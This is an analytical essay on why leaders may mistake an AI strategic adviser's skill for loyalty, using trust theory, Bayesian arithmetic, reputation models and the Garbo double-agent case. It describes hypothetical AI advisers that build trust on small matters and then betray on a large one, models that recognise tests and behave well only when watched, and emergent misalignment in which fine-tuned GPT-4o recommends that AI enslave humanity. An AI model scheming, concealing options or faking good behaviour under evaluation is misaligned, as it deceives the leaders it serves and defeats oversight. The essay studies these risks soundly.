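# Competence mistaken for benevolence: how leaders come to trust the motives of AI advisers

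## Skill, good intentions and trust: the terms of the problem

An AI strategist is an AI system that recommends strategic or operational courses of action to a political or military leader. A leader who follows its advice is making two separate bets, that the system plans well and that its plans serve her ends rather than someone else's. The first bet is on what researchers who study trust call ability, or competence. The second is on the system's intentions, which they divide into benevolence, meaning that it wants the good of the person who trusts it, and integrity, meaning that it keeps to principles this person accepts. A run of good advice is clear evidence of ability. People readily take it as evidence of good intentions too, though it may not be.

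Suppose a defence minister has had such a system for eighteen months. It has advised her on some forty matters, from convoy routes to whether a neighbour's military exercise was only an exercise, and almost all of the advice turned out well. It now recommends moving two brigades off the northern border to reinforce the coast. The recommendation rests on thousands of intelligence reports that her staff could not read in a week, and she has four hours to decide. Her generals can confirm that the roads will take the brigades and that the fuel will last, but not whether the move serves her country or someone who wants its northern border weak.

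### What such systems do now

No government has announced that it has put an AI system in charge of strategy, and no publicly known system matches the minister's machine. The closest are planning aids, and the most informative public trial of them is DASH 3, the third in a US Air Force series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The Air Force ran it in Las Vegas in the autumn of 2025. American, Canadian and British operators worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft off a damaged base or protecting a Navy ship adrift, and six companies and one in-house team supplied software to solve the same problems. According to the Air Force's own account, DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, the software produced plans in under a minute, and the best of it was rated 97% "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48%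 of their plans passed.

That gap should be heavily discounted, mostly for reasons that Colonel John Ohlund, who led the effort, gave in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The 97% figure is for one unnamed company, which had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing material so that its software could process them. The human planners were deliberately working outside their normal training, had one hour, and used unclassified stand-ins for the networks they knew. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps his team identifies in producing an executable plan.

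The event was also only a two-week sprint, as a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks notes. In the previous trial, DASH 2, the Department of War (the Pentagon) rated the software only as accurate as people. So the figures of 97 against 48 compare the best of several tools, on data its makers had prepared, with people working in unfamiliar conditions. The evidence for speed is stronger, since the software needed less than ten seconds in DASH 2.

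Officers already work with similar tools. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system does not select or strike targets by itself and commanders stay in charge of every decision. The US Army has COA-GPT, which generates and compares planning options for officers, according to the Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Formally, a human decides in all these cases, as in the minister's. The *War on the Rocks* commentary raises the worry that officers will come to trust polished output that they did not build and cannot easily check, which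 would give quite junior people a smaller version of the minister's problem.

### The model of trust

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the DASH 3 operators, was sceptical at first. She told DVIDS that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust in the system. Her reaction is sensible, since software that gets most of a plan right gives operators a good starting point. But "trust" is a vague word, and the usual way of making it more precise comes from three management scholars who were writing about managers and employees.

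Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Vulnerability is the most important part of this definition. The minister trusts the system if she is willing to move the brigades on its recommendation, knowing that she could lose a province as a result.

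What makes someone worth trusting is a separate matter, and they call it trustworthiness. Going through 23 earlier accounts, some of which named a single quality and one of which named ten, they settled on ability, benevolence and integrity. (Aristotle, they observe, had nearly the same list in the *Rhetoric*: intelligence, character and goodwill.)

Ability, on their account, is specific to a domain. You might trust a brilliant analyst with the figures but not with an important customer, so it matters what you are trusting someone to do. Benevolence is the extent to which you believe that the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit in it. Their example is a mentor who helps a protégé although nobody requires or rewards it. Integrity requires that the other party hold to some principles and that you find those principles acceptable. A firm that consistently pursues profit at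 any cost would therefore lack integrity in your eyes unless you accepted that principle.

The model also includes the truster's propensity to trust, a fairly stable trait that varies from person to person. It determines how far people will trust a stranger they know nothing about, and it can strengthen the effect of what they learn later. Two ministers with the same system and the same forty results may well trust it to different degrees.

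The minister takes a risk only when she acts on her trust, by moving the brigades. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, meaning what they might gain or lose for reasons unrelated to the other party. A leader acts on the advice when the level of trust, T, is greater than the perceived risk, R. Mayer and colleagues offer no common scale for the two, so the comparison can't be calculated. It explains why the minister could follow the system on convoy routes for a year and a half and then balk at the border, though her trust had not changed. It also implies that a leader who underrates the stakes will act on very little trust.

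### How trust grows

Mayer and colleagues expect people to learn about these qualities at different speeds. An employee can learn about a new manager's integrity from other people and by watching him, before she has had many dealings with him, so they propose that integrity matters most at the start. She learns whether he means well by her in particular only through their dealings, so benevolence matters more as the relationship develops. They don't explicitly say where ability fits in this sequence, but skill shows as soon as there is a task to do, so she presumably learns about it before benevolence too. To find out what the manager will do with her vulnerability, the employee may first have to make herself vulnerable, which Mayer and colleagues liken to blind faith.

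Someone who takes a risk on another party thinks better of that party if it goes well and worse if it goes badly. The outcome can change her view of the party's ability, benevolence or integrity. In their example, a manager gives an employee a critical task, the employee does it very well, and the manager may credit any of the three qualities, "depending upon the situation". They do not say how the manager *ought* to divide the credit.

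That omission matters a great deal for an AI strategist. The model allows the minister to credit forty good plans to the system's good will, and familiar habits of judgement, such as the halo effect (letting one known quality colour ratings of the others), push people to do so. The loop can also repeat many times unchecked. Each success raises trust, and the added trust is enough for the leader to accept a higher risk, which brings another success. A leader could go from trusting the system with convoy routes to trusting it with brigades without ever asking whose ends the plans serve.

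### Ability, benevolence and integrity apart

In Mayer and colleagues' account, the three qualities are related but can vary independently. Benedict Arnold, for example, was among the most capable American field commanders of the Revolutionary War, and his skill got him command of West Point, a post valuable to the British. When George Washington appointed him in 1780, Arnold was already negotiating with the British on a price for surrendering it.

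The opposite case is a devoted aide who misreads a fuel table, which can strand a division despite his devotion. A chief of staff is harder to classify if he is sure that the minister will lose her nerve and hides the casualty estimates so that she will approve an operation he sincerely believes will save the country. He is competent and wants what is good for her, but she can no longer rely on what he tells her. An AI system would have the same defect if it left out an option because it predicted that she would choose badly.

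Mayer and colleagues also describe a potential mentor who has exceptional ability and is well known for his integrity, but has no particular attachment to the employee. If she told him about her mistakes, he would not lie about them, but he might use them for the good of the company at her expense.

### Benevolence without feelings

Words like "attachment" and "wanting" are awkward to apply to software. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, which rules out some cases. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. A ballistics calculator is in the same category as the weather. An AI strategist is harder to classify, because it selects among options in response to what the leader tells it and could select ones that serve ends other than the leader's. Since the definition depends on how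 the trusting person perceives the other party, it can apply even if nobody has settled whether the machine really has volition.

Benevolence in an AI system can mean having aims that favour the leader's legitimate interests. An aim here is an outcome that the system's recommendations tend to favour across many situations, especially those where the leader's interest conflicts with another. The system need not have feelings. For example, developers might train one system to secure the country's objectives at the lowest cost, while another system's training happens to reward plans that use a certain manufacturer's drones. Both could recommend the same convoy routes for eighteen months and first differ when the best plan needs no drones. The definition is limited to legitimate interests because a system that helped a leader cancel an election would be obedient to her but not benevolent in this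 sense.

The same planning skill can serve either side. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis division, said in November 2026 that the tools his service uses to explore friendly courses of action "apply equally well on the 'red' side", the enemy's side in a wargame. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force plans to use them for both sides.

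A calculator can only be reliable or unreliable, and any intentions behind it belong to the people who built it. This description is incomplete for large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. A federal court wrote in 2026, in a ruling posted online as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, that such models can produce responses that diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little or no human supervision. A developer's good intentions therefore don't guarantee that the system will act in line with them.

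### Whose intentions

The aims a system acquired in training can distort its advice. So can the intentions of its developer and of whoever controls the system in use, who might be the minister's own office, a rival ministry or an intruder.

Courts are already considering the developer's part. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, objecting to a company's having a policy preference "baked into the model". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation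 in September by two votes to one, a month after a judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law as unlawful retaliation for the company's views. Anthropic has since challenged the appeals ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), published in November.

The majority's reasoning bears on the minister's problem. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained the model could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the model after deployment, and that the law did not require the supplier to have hostile intent. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this looks mostly like a dispute over integrity, because the company holds to principles that the customer does not accept. Anthropic's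 case against autonomous weapons also rests partly on ability, since the company says AI is not yet reliable enough for them. Anthropic had at least stated its limits openly, whereas another developer might leave limits in a model without announcing them or without knowing they were there.

An enemy can influence the system's advice without touching its software. As the commentary in War on the Rocks points out, he can feed it decoy formations and spoofed signals. If the staff defer to the output, he gains something, even if the system's aims are faultless. Mayer and colleagues state that their model covers one trusting party and one trusted party, so the minister has to apply it more than once. She could be satisfied about the developer and still know nothing about an intruder.

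### Trust, reliance and confidence in performance

Trust is easily confused with reliance and with confidence in performance. Reliance is acting on a system's advice or using its output in place of one's own work. It is behaviour, so an observer can count it. Confidence in performance is the expectation that a system will get familiar kinds of task right, so it concerns only ability. The minister may be quite sure that the system's fuel figures are correct and still be unwilling to risk the border on its plan.

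Reliance without trust is common. Mayer and colleagues point out that people cooperate with those they distrust when a control would punish betrayal, or when they have no alternative. A minister with four hours and no other plan may follow the system while trusting it very little. If her generals can check every step of a convoy route it proposes, relying on it leaves her hardly vulnerable, so she hardly needs to trust it. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and his subordinates therefore keep bad news from him.

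Trust is therefore hard to measure. Mayer and colleagues call it the most problematic part of their model to test, because trust is a willingness, which can't be observed until somebody acts on it. They recommend asking people about it and recording their behaviour separately. A log of accepted recommendations shows reliance but not the reasons for it. Judging by her remarks, Lieutenant Nguyen's "trust" was mostly confidence in the software's performance. She had watched it draft plans that a planner could finish, in an exercise where nobody had given it any other side to serve.

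## What a record of good advice shows and what it leaves untested

A minister with forty pieces of advice behind her, almost all of them good, could easily reason as follows.

1. The adviser has succeeded often.
2. Success on this scale needs skill.
3. An adviser this good must be on our side.
4. So we can trust it with more.

Her files show that the adviser has succeeded often, though there is room to argue about what counts as success. It is also reasonable to say that success on this scale needs skill, because a lucky guesser would fail well before the fortieth decision. From these two claims she can conclude that the adviser is skilled, but not that it has good intentions. To get from "skilled" to "we can trust it with more", she also has to assume that an adviser this good must be on our side. It would be paranoid to assume instead that an adviser this good must be working for someone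 else, but that fits the forty results and the adviser's skill equally well.

People who believe that a very good adviser must be on their side may think that skill and loyalty tend to go together, for instance because developers who take care over one also take care over the other. That may be true, but the minister can't learn it from how her convoys fared, because it is a fact about developers. Others may think that a disloyal adviser would have done some damage by now. The record is relevant to this second reason, but whether it supports it depends on what a disloyal adviser would have done in the same forty cases.

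Even if the adviser were loyal, her conclusion would not quite follow, because ability is specific to a domain and routing convoys is a different job from holding a border.

### Likelihood ratios

An observation supports a hypothesis against its rival only if the observation is more likely when that hypothesis is true. Suppose a drawer holds two coins that look alike. One is fair and the other lands heads nine times in ten. You take one out at random and toss it, and it lands heads. The chance of that was 0.9 with the weighted coin and 0.5 with the fair one, and 0.9 divided by 0.5 is 1.8. This number is the likelihood ratio. To update your view, you multiply the odds you would have given before the toss by the ratio, which is Bayes' theorem written in odds:

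odds after = odds before × (chance of the observation if A is true ÷ chance of the observation if B is true)

Your odds began at 1 to 1, so the first head raises them to 1.8 to 1, or about 64% for the weighted coin. A second head raises them to 3.24 to 1, or 76%. A tail has a probability of 0.1 with the weighted coin and 0.5 with the fair one, so it divides your odds by five.

Now suppose both coins are weighted equally and differ only in which mint struck them. Either coin has a 0.9 chance of landing heads, so the ratio of the two chances is 1, and you could not learn from any number of tosses which mint yours came from.

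### Twenty successes

Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 40% chance that her adviser is skilled and loyal, a 10% chance that it is skilled and disloyal, and a 50% chance that it is unskilled and loyal. Skilled advisers succeed nine times in ten, whether or not they are loyal, and unskilled ones succeed five times in ten. The adviser then succeeds twenty times in a row.

| Adviser | Before | Chance of twenty successes | After |
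|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and loyal | 40% | 12% | 80% |
| Skilled and disloyal | 10% | 12% | 20% |
| Unskilled and loyal | 50% | about one in a million | under 0.001% |

The record is very strong evidence of skill. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is skilled rather than unskilled by 1.8, so twenty successes multiply them by about 127,000. Eighteen successes and two failures would still multiply them by about 1,570. Both figures assume that the twenty matters are independent of one another.

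Like the two weighted coins, the loyal skilled adviser and the disloyal skilled adviser were equally likely to produce this record, so the odds between them are still 4 to 1 in favor of loyalty. The minister has every reason to feel pleased with her adviser, but the chance that the adviser is disloyal has risen from 10% to 20%. This is because all the unskilled advisers in this example were loyal, and the successes rule them out. Their half of the probability passes to the skilled advisers, four parts to the loyal and one to the disloyal.

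Most of this change happens early. The chance that the adviser is disloyal is 13% after one success, 19% after five and 19.9% after ten. If her machine behaves like the adviser in the example, she learned almost nothing about its loyalty from the last thirty of her forty matters.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The chance of disloyalty doubles partly because the chosen numbers include no unskilled, disloyal advisers. If a fifth of the unskilled advisers were also disloyal, the chance would be 20% both before and after the record. If most of them were disloyal (say 30% of all advisers were unskilled and disloyal, and 20% unskilled and loyal), it would fall from 40% to 20%, and the minister would be right to be reassured by the successes. A record of success can therefore raise or lower her estimate of an adviser's loyalty, but only through the link between skill and loyalty that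 she assumed beforehand.

In all of these versions, the odds among skilled advisers stay at the 4 to 1 she started with. A minister who started at 49 to 1 would end up 98% sure of her adviser's loyalty, and one who started at even odds would end up 50% sure, even if both had the same forty results and did the arithmetic correctly. Their conclusions differ because of information from outside the record, such as who built the system, what its builders trained it to do and who can access it now.

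The example also assumes that a disloyal adviser succeeds exactly as often as a loyal one, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that a disloyal adviser spoils a plan now and then, and so succeeds only seven times in ten. Twenty straight successes would then favour loyalty by about 150 to 1, and the minister could be more than 99% sure of it. So the argument that a disloyal adviser would have done some damage by now is strong against an adviser that does damage regularly, but it has no force against one that had nothing to gain from doing damage in those forty matters, or one that was waiting for a better opportunity.

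### Occasions on which interests diverge

A system's bias towards one manufacturer's drones shows only when the best plan doesn't need them. A diverging-interest test is an occasion like this, when the best course for the leader is not the one a disloyal adviser would prefer.

After twenty successes, the minister puts the probability that her adviser is loyal at 80%. On the next matter, their interests diverge. A loyal adviser would act well with probability 0.9, since it sometimes makes mistakes, and a disloyal one with probability 0.3. The adviser acts well, which is three times as likely if it is loyal, so the odds of loyalty rise from 4:1 to 12:1 and the probability to about 92%. A second such occasion would raise it to 97%. Had the adviser acted badly, which is seven times as likely if it is disloyal (0.7 against 0.1), the probability would have fallen to about 36%. One such occasion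 is stronger evidence about loyalty than all twenty successes.

The starting odds still matter. The minister who began at even odds reaches only 75% after one good result and needs three to pass 95%. The one who began at 49 to 1 was already at 98% before the test.

Good advice is also evidence only against motives that would have made the system less likely to give it. Suppose the 20% chance of disloyalty consists of a 10% chance that the system favours the drone manufacturer and a 10% chance that it favours the hostile neighbour. The system then recommends a good plan that uses no drones, which an adviser working for the neighbour would have done as readily as a loyal one. The chance of loyalty rises only to about 86%, and the chance that the system favours the neighbour rises from 10% to nearly 11%. The second figure is the one that matters when the system proposes moving two brigades off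 the northern border.

Even a loyal adviser may hold back good advice to protect its reputation. Morris (1997) modelled an adviser who is either good, and wants what is best for the decision maker, or biased, and always wants to push her in one direction. Advice that matches the bias damages the adviser's reputation even when it proves right, while advice against it improves that reputation even when it proves wrong. A good adviser who wants to be listened to next time may therefore avoid saying something true because a biased one would have said the same. Morris's example is an investment adviser who doesn't recommend profitable trades, so that nobody suspects her of offloading surplus stock. Similarly, a loyal system that had learned to protect the minister's confidence in it might leave drones out of a plan that needed them. If the decision is important enough, the good adviser in Morris's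 model tells the truth, because getting it right matters more to her than her reputation. Advice on minor decisions is therefore a poor test of an adviser's motives, even when the adviser is loyal.

### Why an enemy tells the truth

The figure of 0.3 for the disloyal adviser assumes that it usually betrays the leader when it can, but a patient adviser might not. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a decision maker who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives she does not know. He is either a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. In each round he has information relevant to her decision and either tells her the truth or lies. She acts, then finds out whether he lied. He can show that he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by consistently giving her accurate and valuable information.

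The friend in this model never lies, so a single lie exposes the enemy and ends his influence. Suppose misleading the minister about a convoy is worth 1 to him and misleading her about the northern border is worth 50. If he sees one chance in ten that she will ever consult him about the border, waiting is worth about 5 to him, so he will tell the truth about the convoy and anything else worth less than 5, and lie about anything worth more. (These figures are a simplification, since Sobel's decision maker also reasons about what the enemy will do.) He lies when the matter is worth more to him than the future influence he would lose. That can happen because the stakes are very high or because he has little future influence left to lose, for instance if he expects her to replace him next month.

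Later theorists have found the same pattern in many settings. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe early trust-building followed by exploitation as typical of such models. They add a variation in which a spy hides what she knows so that her target will think her ignorant and act more openly.

A sensible leader might see this coming. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) shows what happens if she does, using an example adapted from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson. A board fills a post in each of five periods. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each time. An able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he really shares its views. If there were only one period, the board would choose the dull candidate.

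Over five periods, an able candidate with the wrong views gets a payoff of 3 for each period in which he holds the post and follows his own policy, 2 if he holds it and follows the board's, and 1 if he is out of the post and does as he likes. If he follows his own policy in the third period, the board drops him and he gets 3, then 1, then 1, for a total of 5. If he follows the board's policy, he gets 2 and can expect 4 from the last two periods, for a total of 6. So he follows the board's policy for the first three periods. In the fourth, the two choices are worth the same to him, and he makes each with probability one half. In the fifth, he does as he likes because there is no later period in which to hold the post.

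The board understands all this, and after three good periods it still puts the chance that he shares its views at one in three. Both kinds of candidate would have behaved well so far, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A good fourth period raises the chance to one in two, because half of the bad candidates would have revealed themselves by then. The board was still right to hire him, since he gave it twice as much value in each of those periods as the dull man would have. A leader can likewise make full use of an adviser on small matters without drawing any conclusion about its loyalty.

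People do not reason like the board. Ettinger and Jehiel (2021), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had pairs of subjects play a game like Sobel's for twenty periods, in which the fifth counted for five or ten times as much as any other. In the main version, one sender in five was a computer program that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the more they misled the receiver. Roughly a quarter of the time, these senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth, which earned them more than any other strategy observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught the sender in a lie showed no special caution in the fifth period.

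Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to coarse reasoning by about three quarters of the subjects. The receivers knew that the human senders lied about half the time overall, and many seem to have assumed that each message had an even chance of being a lie. On that assumption, out of 100 senders, all 20 programs but only about 5 of the 80 people would have told the truth four times running. A sender with a clean record would then be a program four times in five, and the chance of a lie in the fifth period would be 10%. But about 20 of the 80 people told the truth four times so that they could lie in the fifth period. A sender with a clean record was about as likely to be one of them as to be a program, so the real chance of a lie was not far short of one half. These receivers updated consistently on the evidence, but they were wrong about how a liar behaves.

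Telling the receivers what the senders wanted made little difference the first two times they played, though the receivers learned something with more practice. This was a laboratory game between strangers, and a minister deciding about a border would take more care than the receivers did. She would also have less practice, since she may face a decision of that size only once.

The usual safeguard is to start small and raise the stakes as the adviser proves itself. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies this arrangement with the roles reversed, so that the decision maker has the hidden bias and the adviser must decide how much to tell her. If the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both starts with small stakes and raises them, and the larger the conflict, the smaller the start and the steeper the rise. It works because the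 biased party keeps imitating an unbiased one as long as the larger stakes are still to come. Good behaviour is still some evidence of good motives, because a biased party sometimes reveals its bias early. For the minister, starting small limits what she can lose at first and probably gets her good service along the way. But the prospect of larger decisions gives a disloyal adviser a reason to behave, and that reason is gone once she hands over the largest one. The adviser's record was made while that reason still applied, so it doesn't test how the adviser will behave without it.

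The minister could misjudge an AI system's motives even if it isn't scheming like Sobel's enemy, because a system whose aims happen to match hers on convoys would build the same record. Whether an AI system could recognise a test and behave well for that reason is part of the wider, unsolved problem of inferring a system's goals from its behaviour.

### Garbo

British intelligence carried out Sobel's strategy against Germany forty years before he published it. In 1941 the British three times turned away Juan Pujol, a Catalan who loathed Nazism and had offered them his services. He then persuaded German intelligence in Madrid that he was a fanatical Nazi on his way to London, but moved to Lisbon instead and made up reports on Britain from a guidebook and library magazines. By April 1942 he was in London, where MI5, the British security service, took him on as a double agent codenamed Garbo.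 According to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, went on to invent 27 sub-agents, and the first aim was to build German confidence in them until the Allies could use them for military deception.

The Germans would stop trusting a spy who was always wrong, but accurate reports could get people killed, so MI5 sent information that was true but useless. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one of the imaginary agents reported a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 timed it to arrive too late for the Germans to act on it. They replied, "we are sorry they arrived too late but your last reports were magnificent".

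A loyal German agent might well have sent that letter, but so might one working for the British, because sending it did the British no harm. The letter was about equally likely in either case, so it was almost no evidence of Garbo's loyalty. His German controllers treated it as a triumph. They had reason to think he had excellent sources, but they credited him with loyalty as well.

The most skilful part of the deception imitated a diverging-interest test. On 5 June 1944 Garbo told the Germans to listen for an urgent message at 03:00 the next morning, when he would report that troops in Southampton had received embarkation kit, including vomit bags, and that the invasion force was about to leave for France. A warning at that hour could do the Allies little harm, because the landings were due the same morning, but it looked like something a British agent would never give away. The German radio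 operator missed the appointment, which made Garbo look even better, and Garbo scolded his controllers for their negligence. A test of loyalty works only if a disloyal adviser must sacrifice something to pass it, and the Germans seem not to have asked what the British gave up by sending this warning.

Three days after the landings, Garbo sent the lie that his earlier work had been meant to support. He reported that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais, from an army group under General Patton that was waiting to cross from south-east England. The army group did not exist. Germany kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions in the Pas de Calais through July and August. Field Marshal von Rundstedt, the German commander-in-chief, rejected Rommel's proposal to move divisions from there to Normandy. On 29 July the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded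 him the Iron Cross.

This is MI5's account of its own success, and Garbo's reputation does not explain the whole result. Hitler had thought all along that the Allies would land near Calais, so a less trusted agent might have persuaded him too. Other double agents were feeding the Germans pieces of the same story. According to MI5, J. C. Masterman, the Oxford historian it recruited to the double-agent operation, later wrote that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". If so, German intelligence could have checked Garbo's reports against those of its other agents in Britain and found that they agreed. A leader who checks one AI strategist against another from the same developer may have a similar problem.

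*Le Bureau des Légendes*, a formal model of double agents whom two rival agencies coerce into serving both, implies that such arrangements always collapse eventually, partly because each side keeps revising its beliefs about the agent. Pujol, however, was a volunteer, and the Germans were still grateful to him seven weeks after the landings, when a collapse would have come too late to do them much good. They could have found grounds for doubt earlier, without consulting any other agent, by counting how many of his accurate and important reports had arrived in time to hurt the Allies. His letter about the Clyde convoy, for example, had arrived too late.

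## When skill is evidence of good intentions

Although Garbo's German controllers were wrong to trust him, most ministers who trust a successful general are right to, because armies contain many capable officers and very few traitors. Inferring loyalty from skill may be bad logic, but it works remarkably well with people, and there are decent arguments that it should work with AI advisers too.

### Advisers with something to lose

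The minister knows more about the general than his record, even if his record is all she thinks about. Before he reached her office, the army spent twenty-five years vetting him, comparing him with rivals and watching how he behaved under pressure. He lives in the country he helps to defend. If someone catches him slanting his advice, he loses his career and possibly his freedom.

The American political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on incentives like these. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) he argued that you trust someone when you think he has reasons of his own to take your interests seriously, most often because he wants his relationship with you to continue. Such a person "encapsulates" your interests in his own, so the account is known as encapsulated interest. It requires less than the benevolence in Mayer and colleagues' model, since the adviser need not wish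 you well for your own sake, but more than interests that happen to coincide. A haulier who earns a fee for each delivery wants the minister's convoy to arrive, but he would be just as willing to deliver for her neighbour.

Hardin uses an example from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*. A lieutenant colonel secretly lends army money to a merchant, Trifonov, who trades with it at a fair and brings it back each time with a present. When the colonel is about to lose his command, Trifonov keeps the latest loan and denies ever receiving any money. He had repaid every earlier loan, but he had done so while he could still expect another. The enemy in Sobel's model stops telling the truth for much the same reason.

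Screening gives a leader a different reason to trust a capable adviser. Suppose one in ten of the capable people who might advise the minister is disloyal, and that vetting and a long career remove nine in ten of the disloyal and none of the loyal. The odds that a capable adviser is loyal are then 9 to 1 before screening and 90 to 1, or about 99%, after it. His successes may add nothing to the case for his loyalty, but she would not notice, because she is right to trust him anyway. This is probably why inferring loyalty from skill feels so natural, since among people a long record in a senior post nearly always comes with years of screening.

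A career also includes real tests of how an adviser behaves when his interests diverge from his leader's. An officer who tells his superior that the superior's favourite plan will fail risks his promotion. Ulysses Grant had years of this sort of evidence about William Sherman, his fellow Union general in the American Civil War.

None of this is foolproof. Benedict Arnold had his leg shattered at Saratoga while fighting for the side he later betrayed. But by 1780 he had debts, a grievance about promotion and a reprimand from Washington after a court martial, so anyone who examined his interests as well as his battle record would have found reason to worry.

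An AI strategist doesn't share the risk of defeat. It has no family in danger, and a copy of it would run just as well on the victor's servers. Its developer might lose a customer, but the system doesn't automatically share its developer's interests.

Reputation is a harder case. Bad conduct does hurt developers, sometimes by delaying a product, but it is less clear what the system itself loses. The minister could replace it, and if training had given it aims that depended on staying in use, it might behave well to avoid being replaced. This would arguably satisfy Hardin's definition, but Trifonov also behaved well to protect an arrangement that benefited him.

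An AI adviser could be screened more thoroughly than a general, because nobody can put a candidate for chief of staff through the same crisis a thousand times with small variations. OpenAI reports that its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, included a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent. But the value of screening depends on how often disloyal candidates fail. Suppose the odds that a system is loyal start at 9 to 1. If every loyal system passes but half the disloyal ones do too, passing raises the odds only to 18 to 1. If nearly all the disloyal systems recognise the test and behave, the odds barely change.

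AI models' ability to recognise tests is already a practical problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the environment in which METR was testing it. OpenAI then reported more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the newer model's system card (the developer's report on its safety tests), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An officer may also suspect that he is being watched, but he would find it hard to keep up an act for twenty-five years.

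### Understanding an aim and holding it

Another argument for the inference doesn't depend on vetting. Advice counts as good only if it gets the leader what she wanted. So an adviser with forty successes must have worked out her aims, including unwritten ones such as not offending the neutral country next door, and served them forty times. It is fair to ask whether good intentions require anything more.

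There is some reason to treat skill as evidence of good intentions. An adviser that doesn't know what the minister wants is not much use to her, however good its intentions. Developers treat understanding as part of alignment, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites better understanding of "user intent" to support its claim that the model is the company's most aligned.

People need to understand others' aims to work against them, just as they do to help them. A fraudster who sells fake annuities knows what his customers want from retirement, perhaps better than their children do. The double agent Garbo and his case officer were useful to MI5 because they understood so well what German intelligence hoped to hear. An adviser holds an aim, rather than merely understanding it, if it keeps pursuing that aim when another course would suit it better. Only a diverging-interest test, in which the adviser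 would gain by abandoning the aim, can show this.

The phrase "what she wanted" is also ambiguous. The minister marks a convoy as a success if the supplies arrive on time and without losses, but she also wants many things that don't appear in the files. For example, she wants the drivers to sleep, the trucks to stay off a bridge that the engineers have closed, and the northern depots to keep enough spare parts for the autumn.

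A system that pursues only punctual arrival will recommend the same routes as one that pursues all of this, as long as the quickest way to move the supplies also respects everything else she cares about. When it doesn't, the indifferent system will probably do better on punctuality, because it has more routes to choose from, including the one over the closed bridge. So among equally skilled systems, the one with the best record on the measured aim may be the one that gives the least weight to her other aims.

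### Whether good qualities come together in language models

Language models may be a special case in which skill is evidence of good intentions. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, in which careful experts are often honest as well, so a model that has picked up the expertise may also have picked up the scruples. Researchers have found that narrow training can change a model's conduct in general, which gives this idea some support.

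Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, by training it further on just 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model about unrelated subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers.

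One explanation for why training on faulty code leads to opinions about enslaving people is that a model learns general misconduct more easily than misconduct limited to code. Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post and so weak evidence, summarises a study which found that general misconduct fits the training examples with less error than the narrow version and is more robust to disturbance. Before the experiments, the researchers surveyed AI safety experts, who failed to predict that the misconduct would spread.

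Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, tried to separate the narrow lesson from the broad effect. They varied the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning and found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better in general. The training changed the model's internal activity on both the training examples and the evaluation questions, and the two changes overlapped to a moderate or high degree. The misalignment still varied between questions, and the activity a question produced inside the model before the fine-tuning could help predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards.

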